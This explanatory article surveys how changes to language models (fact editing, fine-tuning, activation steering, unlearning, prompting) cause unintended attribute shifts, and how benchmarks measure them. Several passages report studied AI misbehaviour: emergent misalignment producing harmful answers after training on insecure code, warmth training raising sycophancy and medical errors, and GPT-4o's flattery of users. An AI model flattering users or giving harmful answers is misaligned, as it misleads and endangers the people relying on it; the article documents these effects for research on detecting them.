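# Detecting unintended attribute changes after editing language models

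## What is an unintended attribute change?

An unintended attribute change is a shift in a quality of a language model's output, such as its honesty, warmth or formality, caused by a modification aimed at something else. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes ten factual edits to a small model, including one about the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. The edited model then produced unrelated text about Belarus and Albania.

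A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It converts the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. What each layer does to the activations depends on the weights, billions of numbers that take their values during training on a very large body of text. A modification is any deliberate change to how such a model behaves. The base model is the model before the modification, and the modified model is the result. (Engineers also use "base model" for a model with no training as a chat assistant, which is a different thing.)

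### Five ways to modify a model

Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights so that it states a different fact. Editing methods represent the fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object; *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the example of "Rome", "is located in" and "Italy". Many methods treat certain middle layers as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a pattern of activations that serves as a key, and the layer outputs a value that makes the right answer more probable. These methods find those layers and change their weights so that the same key produces a new value.

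The entries in this table overlap, however. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports overlap in every layer of every model it covers, though less in larger models, and concludes that an edit about the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky would also affect the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) presents evidence that facts stored in similar weights respond alike to an edit even when they are logically unrelated. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the activations for pairs of facts before any edit, then edited one fact and measured how much the model's predictions about the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between the similarity of the activations and the size of the change ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. They chose pairs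 that covered both small and large changes, which tends to raise a correlation, but the pattern held for every model and method.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, adjusting its weights so that the example answers become more probable. But no set of examples shows one trait in isolation. In human writing, warmth tends to occur together with a reluctance to contradict. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, therefore predicted that training a model to be warmer would make it less accurate. They rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content, and trained five models on them. The rate of wrong answers to factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. Three of the models were also trained in the same way on replies in a cold style, and their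 error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before training, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the increase. The result is consistent with the idea that the traits are correlated in training text, but the experiment did not trace the errors to any particular text.

Correlated text may be only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a small group of directions in the activations, already present before fine-tuning, that together act like a character the model can take on. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to an unmodified model produced misalignment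 of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence for the models tested, but in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) still describe the cause as contested, because each rival explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model generates text. The usual recipe starts with two sets of examples, one that shows the attribute and one that lacks it. The developer averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the developer adds some amount of it at a chosen layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

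h′ = h + α · n · v

where h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, α is the strength of the push, and n is a factor that makes strengths comparable between layers.

If the directions for two attributes point partly the same way, steering a model along one also changes the other. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the facts. Its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Shared directions explain only part of such effects. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity of the directions accounted for at most 23% of the variation in how one behaviour affected another. The steering directions in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B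 MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) were almost at right angles to one another but still produced overlapping changes in behaviour. Evidently, the effects of two edits can converge later in the model even if the edits look independent where they are applied.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) defines the aim of unlearning as removing selected knowledge from a model while preserving its overall usefulness. Many methods fine-tune the model to perform worse on a "forget" set of texts while still performing well on a "retain" set. Structure shared between topics inside the network makes this harder. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this effect in a controlled experiment, described in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on Wikipedia so that the models differed in how much internal structure biology shared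 with other topics, then used three unlearning methods to remove the biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the cleanest separation suffered about a quarter of the damage to other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, the damage was 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped. Because the texts and unlearning methods were the same for all the models, the difference must come from the models themselves, although the special training may have changed more than the separation.

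Prompting changes only the text that the model continues and leaves its weights as they were. A developer can put a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "answer as a friendly expert", before the user's message. A word in the instruction probably also brings out other writing habits that accompanied it in the training text. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that asking for one style often lowers expertise, helpfulness or efficiency. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), instructions to play an expert gave answers more depth of expertise but made them longer, less clear and less direct. The added depth was more a matter of manner than of better facts.

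### Attributes, side effects and inadequate updates

An attribute is a property of a model's outputs that can vary in degree. Some attributes, like length, are easy to count, while others require judgement. A subjective descriptor is a word or short phrase that names an attribute that requires judgement, such as "witty", "manipulative" or "supportive of equality". The target attribute is the one the developer meant to change, and every other attribute that a tester measures is off-target.

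A side effect is a change in an off-target attribute that the developer did not intend. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) give the example of a user who asks for something "light-hearted" and gets something "insulting". They call the opposite failure an inadequate update, where an attribute stays the same or falls when people would expect it to rise along with the target. For example, a user asks for a "thorough" text and gets one that is no more "detailed".

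Both failures show up in the same basic measurement. The tester gives the base model M and the modified model M′ the same n prompts and scores every output for attribute j. The change in the attribute is the mean score of the modified model minus the mean score of the base model:

Δⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ sⱼ(M′, xᵢ) − sⱼ(M, xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th prompt and sⱼ is the score for attribute j. Both models have to answer the same prompts. If the base model answered cheerful questions and the modified model answered complaints, their friendliness scores would differ even if the models were identical.

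Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to be more "thorough", and a tester scores the original and fine-tuned versions from 0 to 100 on four prompts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Attribute | Base model, four prompts | Modified model, same prompts | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thorough (target) | 50, 45, 55, 50 | 75, 70, 72, 71 | 50 | 72 | +22 |
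| detailed (off-target) | 52, 58, 54, 56 | 54, 55, 57, 54 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| friendly (off-target) | 70, 60, 75, 67 | 50, 58, 52, 52 | 68 | 53 | −15 |

The fine-tuning raised "thorough" by 22 points, as intended. "Detailed" did not change, although most people would expect it to, so this is an inadequate update. The 15-point drop in friendliness is a side effect, assuming the developer did not want it.

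Real tests need far more than four prompts, and they usually need several outputs per prompt because a model picks its words partly at random. Domingues and colleagues use roughly 400 test items for each behaviour and sample ten responses to each free-form prompt. They also adjust the differences for how far each score could have moved, since a score that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only 5 points. Steering allows a slightly different calculation because its strength is adjustable. Ong and colleagues score the outputs at five strengths, fit a straight line to the scores, and report the change along that line over the range of strengths at which the model still writes sensible text.

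### Changed, unintended, harmful

A change means that the scores of two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would produce. But a model that has started to ramble may score badly on honesty without having become deceptive, so Domingues and colleagues score coherence separately and leave incoherent answers out of their rates of misbehaviour.

Whether a change was unintended depends on what the developer was trying to do, which scores don't measure. The maker of a legal search tool, for example, might have wanted the 15-point drop in friendliness. Whether a behaviour counts as unintended also depends on the training. If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice then gives more of it, Domingues and colleagues treat that as the expected result. They call it emergent misalignment only if the misbehaviour appears on other subjects.

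Whether an unintended change is harmful depends on who uses the model and for what. Pope and colleagues compared a small model with a version of it trained on the written-out reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. The modified model reasoned step by step, as intended, but it also rejected harmful statements more consistently and put more emphasis on honesty. Those side effects don't need to be repaired. By contrast, the extra medical errors of the warm models are harmful, as is the flattery of users caused by OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. Some harmful changes are also intended, for instance when a person fine-tunes a model to produce abuse.

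### How a language model scores text

Most of the scores in this field come from an LLM judge, a language model used to evaluate outputs. The tester gives the judge a description of an attribute and one or two outputs, and asks for a number or a choice. Testers use LLM judges mainly because they need more scores than human raters could produce. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 outputs for each model they tested and had every one scored on all 67 behaviours, for a total of more than eight million scores per model.

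In graded scoring, the judge rates one output at a time on a scale defined by a written rubric. Domingues and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the strongest form of a misbehaviour, 50 is a partial case and 100 is none. Ong and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 4. Because the judge assigns probabilities to several possible scores, both teams record the average weighted by probability. If the judge puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4, they record 3.4, which detects differences smaller than one point.

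In a paired comparison, the judge receives two outputs for the same task and picks the one that shows more of the attribute. The modified model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means no consistent difference. Jones and colleagues had a model write articles with and without the word "enthusiastic" in the request, then asked GPT-4 which article in each pair was more "dishonest". They shuffled the order because judges can favour an answer for its position. When Llama 3 8B wrote the articles, GPT-4 picked the enthusiastic one as more dishonest 97% of the time.

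A win rate measures how often one text beats another on an attribute, not by how much. The 97% does not mean that nearly all the enthusiastic articles were full of lies. In one pair, the plain article about the James Webb Space Telescope stuck to generalities, while the enthusiastic one announced water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life. A small exaggeration counts as a win just as a fabrication does. Similarly, if the judge's choices followed the invented scores above, the modified model would lose all four comparisons on "friendly", and the prompt with a gap of 2 points would count as much as the one with a gap of 23.

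Graded scores preserve the size of the difference between models, and a tester who adds a third model has to score only the new outputs. But a coarse scale can miss a slight, consistent shift. Paired comparisons can detect such a shift because a judge that gives two answers the same grade may still choose between them side by side. The judge's errors affect both graded scores and paired comparisons.

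## What do the usual tests of a modified model check, and what do they miss?

Researchers who edit facts usually report some of four standard scores, only one of which measures side effects. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) defines all four. Reliability is the edited model's accuracy on the facts the developer set out to change. Generalization is its accuracy on paraphrases of those facts. For example, after an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum the leader of Mexico, the model should also name her when a user asks "Who currently leads Mexico?" (*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, 2026). Portability is accuracy on facts that follow from the edit, and on questions that use another name for the subject or reverse the relation. Locality, or specificity, is how much of the model's knowledge of unrelated facts survives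 the edit.

Portability concerns the other changes that an edit should cause. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that an edit to the footballer Lionel Messi's team might also have to change his league and his country of residence. If the model then names the new team but the old league, the update was inadequate.

The names are not stable. *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for the success of the edit itself, which most papers call reliability, so a reader has to check the formula. Locality also comes in two versions. *ROSE* (2026) compares the edited model with the base model:

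Locality = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ M′(xᵢ) = M(xᵢ) ]

M and M′ are again the base and modified models, xᵢ is an unrelated question, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The modified model therefore passes even when it repeats a mistake the base model made. *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound, also states explicitly that locality is about unchanged behaviour, not accuracy. Many other tests instead compare the modified model's answer with a reference answer from a dataset.

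### How a locality test works

CounterFact, one of the most common datasets for testing edited models, contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model. One of them changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To check for side effects, the dataset includes "neighbourhood" prompts about other native French speakers, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The edited model passes a prompt if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English", and its neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts that it passes.

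In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed that this procedure overlooks large side effects. The prompt about Montesquieu doesn't include Darrieux's name. Many editing methods use the subject's name as the key to the new fact, so the altered weights may have little influence without it. When the name is present, the new fact can affect unrelated completions. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a small model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the word "Louvre" came before the prompt.

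Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edited statement before every test prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME edits one layer, MEMIT spreads the edit over several, and constrained fine-tuning limits how far one layer's weights can move.

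| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, probably because a word that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again. So the harder prompts account for about 20 points of each drop. ROME and MEMIT lose a further 26 and 22 points, and constrained fine-tuning only 5. The ranking reverses too: MEMIT has the best score of the three methods on the old test, and constrained fine-tuning has the best on the new one. (Constrained fine-tuning still does worse when users paraphrase the edited fact.)

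### Shifts that leave the top answer unchanged

The neighbourhood score depends on two words, the old answer and the new one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that the Louvre edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more probable, which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" would not register. They added a measure that covers the model's whole vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

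KL = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / P′(w) )

P(w) is the probability that the base model gives to w as the next word, and P′(w) is the edited model's probability for the same word. The sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. In this invented example, the vocabulary has four words and the prompt asks for Montesquieu's native language.

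| Next word | Base model | Edited model | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| English | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Occitan | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.277 |
| Welsh | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.186 |

"French" is still the most likely answer, and its lead over "English" is the same as before, so the neighbourhood test finds nothing. The KL divergence of 0.186 shows that the edit moved probability between the other two words. In the real experiment on GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME, and about eleven times as large for MEMIT. KL divergence doesn't capture the content of the change, so a shift towards "Welsh" and an equally large shift towards an insult would have the same value.

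Reference answers cause a different problem, because the unedited model's answers often don't match them. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 8B 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, another standard dataset. According to an LLM judge, the model's answers agreed with the dataset's on only about 33% of the questions. For the other two-thirds, a test would be checking whether an edit had preserved knowledge that the model never had. Even where the judge saw agreement, the model's wording matched the reference exactly just 0.5% of the time, since an answer like "MIT" doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

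A more lenient score gives credit for each word the model predicts correctly after the tester supplies the preceding words of the right answer. This score was 40.6% for facts the model had learned and 37.6% for facts it hadn't, so it evidently depends largely on how predictable an answer is once it has begun. For example, many models will continue "Massachusetts" with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model's probabilities with the base model's instead of using reference answers.

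*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports the KL divergence between the original and edited models, along with the overlap between their most likely next words. *KLOD* (2026) measures the divergence after 3,000 edits in a row. But some papers still use the older measures of reliability, generalization and locality, including *ROSE* (November 2026).

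### Which facts and which people

An average over unrelated facts treats every error alike. Halevy and colleagues built Seesaw-CF in 2024 to find out whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of people. It contains 3,516 edits to biographical facts (gender, field of work, native language, place of birth and citizenship) and more than 730,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts. For each person whom the edit did not concern, the tester subtracts the probability of a wrong answer from the probability of the right one, before and after the edit:

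D = [P′(right) − P′(wrong)] − [P(right) − P(wrong)]

A negative D means the edit made the model less confident of the truth. Averaging D separately by race, region and gender shows which groups of people the model became less confident of facts about.

The editing method MEND uses a second network to work out the change in weights. After MEND changed one random person's citizenship in GPT-J to an African or Asian country, the model became less confident about the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from those continents. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries. Of the five models, Mistral-instruct was the most affected when edited with MEMIT. It lost confidence in about a quarter of the comparisons by region, a third of those by race and as many as 37.5% of those by gender. The groups affected varied, however, and constrained fine-tuning of GPT-J particularly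 damaged facts about the language and birthplace of people from North America and Europe.

Seesaw-CF also has 27,010 prompts that ask for a longer description of a person. After edits to gender and citizenship, these descriptions contained more sexism and xenophobia. A test that compares the probabilities of two words could not have detected this change in the text's attributes.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, looked at what edited models write when they answer freely. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. With Llama 2 7B, the edited model gave the right answer 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

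Harder questions explain little of this gap. On the old ZsRE questions, average reliability fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when the researchers changed only the testing procedure. Conventional tests feed the model the correct answer word by word (teacher forcing), so an early mistake doesn't affect the words that follow. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. The editing method GRACE scored 98.6% on ZsRE under these conditions and 3.3% without them, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then continued with false information. After 1,000 successive edits, average success across methods was about 10%.

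These failures mostly concern the edit itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that answers to unrelated questions changed little after a single edit, even under the realistic procedure. But the conventional locality test cuts the output at the same point, which discards most of the text where a change of tone could appear.

A test's result also depends on which unrelated facts it checks. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts, with 200 entities linked by 50 kinds of relation, so that they knew what each model had learned. They then edited facts with ROME. At least 99% of the facts that shared a relation with the edited one survived in every model, compared with between 17% and 57% of the facts that shared its subject.

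CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject. After an edit to Darrieux's language, they test Montesquieu's language but not Darrieux's profession or birthplace. If real models behave like these small ones, the standard test mostly covers the facts least likely to change. The two-word comparison also misses cases where the model has moved to some third answer. In one 12-layer model, this happened for more than half of the facts about the edited subject, since 82% passed the comparison but the model still gave the original answer for only 25%.

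Takahashi and colleagues also found that edits tended to do more damage when their subject had more links to other entities. The correlation between a subject's number of links and the loss of accuracy after an edit was 0.82 to 0.94 in models trained on a network where a few entities have most of the links, as in real life, but only 0.26 to 0.33 in models trained on evenly spread links. So an edit about a famous person probably needs a wider test than an edit about an obscure one. Among a subject's other facts, those with a relation similar to the edited one were more likely to change. The experiment used one editing method and facts only three words long, which limits how far the percentages carry over. The general effect does not seem confined to toy models, though. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi et al., 2025) reports that edits distort a model's internal representations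 of other entities, with supporting evidence from pre-trained Llama and Mamba models.

Many researchers add a test of general ability. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) warned that edits can damage reasoning and question answering, so *SCAN* (2026) includes MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Such exams detect broad damage but can miss narrower kinds. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), several edits to the same subject worked less well than the same number spread over different subjects, but affected performance on other tasks similarly. Exam scores also record only whether an answer is right, not how sure the model was. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (2025) reports that on tasks requiring an understanding of meaning, the probabilities edited models gave to their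 answers rose less than their accuracy.

### Fixed batteries for steering

Researchers who steer activations usually want to change behaviour, so a test limited to facts would be of little use to them. Instead, they run existing benchmarks before and after steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues released the broadest comparison of methods, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). It has 15 metrics and covers 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

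One metric measures success. The targets are 500 concepts, and an LLM judge scores from 0 to 2 how clearly the answer expresses the concept. Most of these are closer to subject matter than to character, since the training examples show answers that bring in content related to the concept. Eleven metrics measure side effects:

| Area | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Language quality | fluency |
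| Task capabilities | general knowledge; language understanding; easy mathematics; relevance to the user's request; compliance with instructions that a program can check |
| Safety and reliability | unsafe answers to harmful requests; refusal of harmless requests; social bias when the context is ambiguous; social bias when it is clear; choosing a true statement over a plausible falsehood |

The remaining three measure whether steering still works in other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

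For each side-effect metric, the researchers first turn the scale so that higher is better. The side-effect delta is then the score of the unsteered model minus the score of the steered one:

ΔM(α) = M(0) − M(α)

where α is the strength of the steering. A positive delta is a loss. To combine the metrics, the researchers divide each delta by the length of its scale and take the plain average of all eleven. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.7 on its scale of 0 to 2, for example, its contribution to the average is a loss of 0.2 / 2 = 0.10.

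Stronger steering generally meant larger side effects. One of the most effective methods, A-PSR, learns a steering direction for every layer and adjusts its strength from word to word. It raised the concept score of the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but caused an average loss of 0.12 as a side effect. The baseline was a short instruction to bring in the concept, which another model wrote and the researchers put before the user's request. No activation steering method, on either model, expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without a larger average side effect.

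Since equal weighting of the eleven benchmarks is arbitrary, the researchers recalculated the averages with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no method beat the prompt on both counts at once. When nearly all the weight fell on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The result is robust for these two models and eleven metrics, but it doesn't show that prompting has no side effects. Some steering methods also reach higher concept scores than the prompt, with a trade-off that a developer may accept.

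Testing only in English can also underestimate the damage. On the smaller model, the researchers compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The concepts usually appeared about as strongly in the other languages, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods, and fluency fell more for 9.

The combined score can hide changes because gains cancel losses. If steering makes a model 10 points better at mathematics and 10 points more biased, the average change is zero, though both attributes have changed. Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU scores, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction. This suggests that particular concepts interact with particular abilities. The methods' rankings also varied between metrics, so the average is a poor guide for a developer who cares about one metric.

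Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, avoid the cancellation by squaring each change. Their benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine areas, among them refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. They steered three models towards five goals: less refusal of harmful requests, less of two kinds of hallucination, and less of two kinds of bias. For each goal they measured the effect on everything else:

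Entanglement = √[ (1/N) · Σ (y_steered − y_base)² ]

N is the number of off-target datasets and y is the score on one of them. In the invented example above, where one score rises by 10 points and the other falls by 10, entanglement is 10 points. The formula drops the direction of each change, so a reader needs the individual scores to tell an improvement from a loss.

Side effects on reasoning were small, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement moved most, by more than 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5% on the other models. The social behaviours were sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming to be human-like, and trying to prolong the conversation. The largest single drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.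 A developer who checked only reasoning would have concluded that the model had barely changed.

These side effects occurred even though the researchers had used KL divergence to screen the steering settings, discarding any that moved the model's next-word probabilities too far on a set of everyday instructions. Entanglement often more than doubled without this filter. But a small divergence on everyday requests evidently does not guarantee that the model will behave as before when a user invites flattery.

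In a small audit from November 2026, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues found a similar gap for steering during training. In preventative steering, a developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less towards that trait, and removes the direction afterwards. Part of the case for preventative steering was that it preserved MMLU scores. The team applied the method to sycophancy and hallucination in three models and also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

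MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the researchers varied the steering strength, and the answers stayed coherent, but compliance with harmful requests still changed. Steering with the hallucination direction greatly reduced compliance on two of the three safety benchmarks, by more than it reduced hallucination. Steering with the sycophancy direction caused smaller changes, and in every model compliance rose on at least one benchmark and fell on another. The large drop looks like an improvement, but much of it may only reverse harm done by the fine-tuning data. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise, but the large ones appeared in all three models.

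### Answers that flip both ways

A benchmark's total score can hide most of the change, even in the attribute that the benchmark measures. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) compared their steering method with fine-tuning by counting the individual answers that changed. The unmodified Gemma 2 2B scored 52.21% on MMLU.

| Modification | Accuracy on MMLU | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Side effect ratio |
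|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55.75% | 1,108 | 1,616 | 0.41 |
| CorrSteer-A | 55.48% | 182 | 697 | 0.21 |

The two modified models have almost the same accuracy, with a net gain of 508 correct answers from fine-tuning and 515 from steering. But fine-tuning flipped 2,724 answers and steering only 879. Fine-tuning made six times as many of the base model's correct answers wrong, and a user who relied on those answers would notice the difference.

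Cho and colleagues summarise this with the side effect ratio, the number of answers that went from right to wrong divided by the number that flipped either way. For fine-tuning that is 1,108 / 2,724 = 0.41. The ratio ignores how many answers flipped in total, so it is easy to misread. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, their most cautious variant turned about 10 right answers wrong and corrected about 10 others, for a ratio of 0.50. Fine-tuning turned 357 wrong and corrected 418, for a ratio of 0.46. By the ratio alone fine-tuning looks slightly safer, although it turned about 35 times as many right answers wrong. The counts are more informative than the ratio, and researchers can get them from any benchmark with right and wrong answers.

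### Which attributes the batteries include

All these tests measure attributes their designers picked in advance, few of which concern manner or character. The editing scores cover facts. SteerScope's only style metric is fluency, so none of its eleven side-effect scores would have to change if steering made an assistant colder, more pompous or less funny. Multiple-choice exams reveal especially little about tone, because the tester records only the letter the model chooses.

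SteeringSafety includes a few character traits, such as sycophancy, and its social behaviours were among the areas that changed most. This is a reason to suspect that traits missing from the test batteries change too. Testing more behaviours helps, and Ong and colleagues scored 67 and tabulated how steering each one affected the others. But someone still has to think of each behaviour to test, and a developer worried about warmth or condescension will usually have to write their own test.

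## How is a test suite built from subjective descriptors?

To test for changes in tone or character, a developer can list the words people might use to describe an answer and have a judge compare the base and modified models on each. A full test suite contains the descriptors, a definition of each one, a set of prompts and the scoring instructions. A developer could build and run one in seven steps:

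1. Collect candidate descriptors, including unwanted ones such as "condescending".
2. Remove or group near-duplicates.
3. Write a gloss for each descriptor, a short definition for the judge to apply.
4. Choose prompts on which each attribute has a chance to appear.
5. Write down which attributes should rise, fall or stay the same.
6. Generate answers to the same prompts from both models.
7. Have the judge score the answers on every descriptor.

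Mistakes in the early steps are hard to notice later, because an attribute missing from the list is never scored, and one that never had a chance to appear looks unchanged in the scores.

### The lexical hypothesis

Psychologists faced the same problem when deciding which personality traits to measure. Many relied on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the differences between people that matter most in daily life end up as words in ordinary language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* names Francis Galton as perhaps one of the first scientists to recognise it. In 1884 he used a dictionary to estimate that English has about a thousand words for character.

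The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to prefer words to sentences. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, point out that a researcher can invent an almost endless number of questionnaire items such as "likes parties", so it is hard to show that any selection of them is representative. A language has a limited number of single words for personality, so a sample of those is easier to defend. They also expect important attributes to have more words, and more frequently used ones. *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?* provides some direct evidence for the link with frequency. Participants used 624 different adjectives to describe people they knew, and raters considered the more frequently used adjectives more important.

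*Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes how psychologists shortened the dictionary lists, which were far too long to use whole. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They sorted them into stable traits ("sociable"), temporary states ("afraid"), judgements of conduct ("worthy"), and a remainder that included physical characteristics and talents. Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 trait terms to 35 variables, mainly because the statistical methods of the time could not handle more. Researchers who reanalysed his data did not find the personality factors he had reported.

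Other psychologists who used Cattell's 35 variables repeatedly found five broad dimensions, now called the Big Five. But they needed to try wider lists to tell how much of this pattern came from his selection. Warren Norman compiled a new list from the dictionary, and Lewis Goldberg cut it to 1,710 adjectives by dropping rare words and those least like lasting dispositions. Goldberg found the same five dimensions in this list and in a set of 475 common adjectives grouped into 131 clusters of close synonyms. A developer who cuts a long list of descriptors to a dozen also risks getting results that depend on the selection, and usually doesn't check them against a wider list.

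Norman also removed purely evaluative words. John and colleagues explain that a word like "excellent" or "irritating" doesn't identify the attribute that led to the judgement. A developer has more reason to keep such words, because a rise in "unpleasant" is a useful warning even if someone then has to read the answers to find out why.

*An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* argues that most lexical catalogues are incomplete because they leave out verbs and nouns. *Observer Bias* objects to presenting word-based dimensions as the biological core of personality, since they may reflect human habits of speech. This objection matters less for a test of outputs, which aims to predict how people would describe a text. Saucier and Goldberg themselves say that personality words describe what can be observed, not its causes. Likewise, a high score for "warm" describes a model's answers but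 doesn't explain the mechanism that produced them.

A more serious problem for this use is that people developed these words to describe each other. English has no everyday adjective for an assistant that avoids adding new software libraries to a user's code, so Ong and colleagues had to describe that behavior in a sentence when they wanted to measure it.

### Where real lists came from

Jones and colleagues started from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles used to train its Claude models. During this training, a model edits its own answers to follow the principles and then learns from the edits, so any side effect a phrase has on the edits could end up in the training data. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract phrases such as "value of freedom" from the constitution and to propose many more for comparison, including "manipulative". They then pruned the results by hand. The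 final list has 210 phrases, 27 of them from the constitution.

For a second experiment, on everyday writing requests, they listed 132 phrases, leaving out many that users would seldom ask for. They stored each phrase with an editing instruction, a wording for the judge ("is more supportive of equality") and a flag showing whether people regularly use it when editing text. Hardly anyone asks for a more "existential" text, but a judge can still decide which of two texts is more existential, so the phrase is useful as an attribute to measure, though not as one to deliberately increase.

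In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected style descriptors from prompts that researchers had written. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for work on chatbots and dialogue systems published between January 2023 and June 2025. They extracted every style feature from the agents' prompts in 127 papers and turned each into an adjective, which gave 462 different features. Three-quarters of these appeared only once. They kept the 16 that appeared at least five times, then merged words with similar meanings, which left 12: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient.

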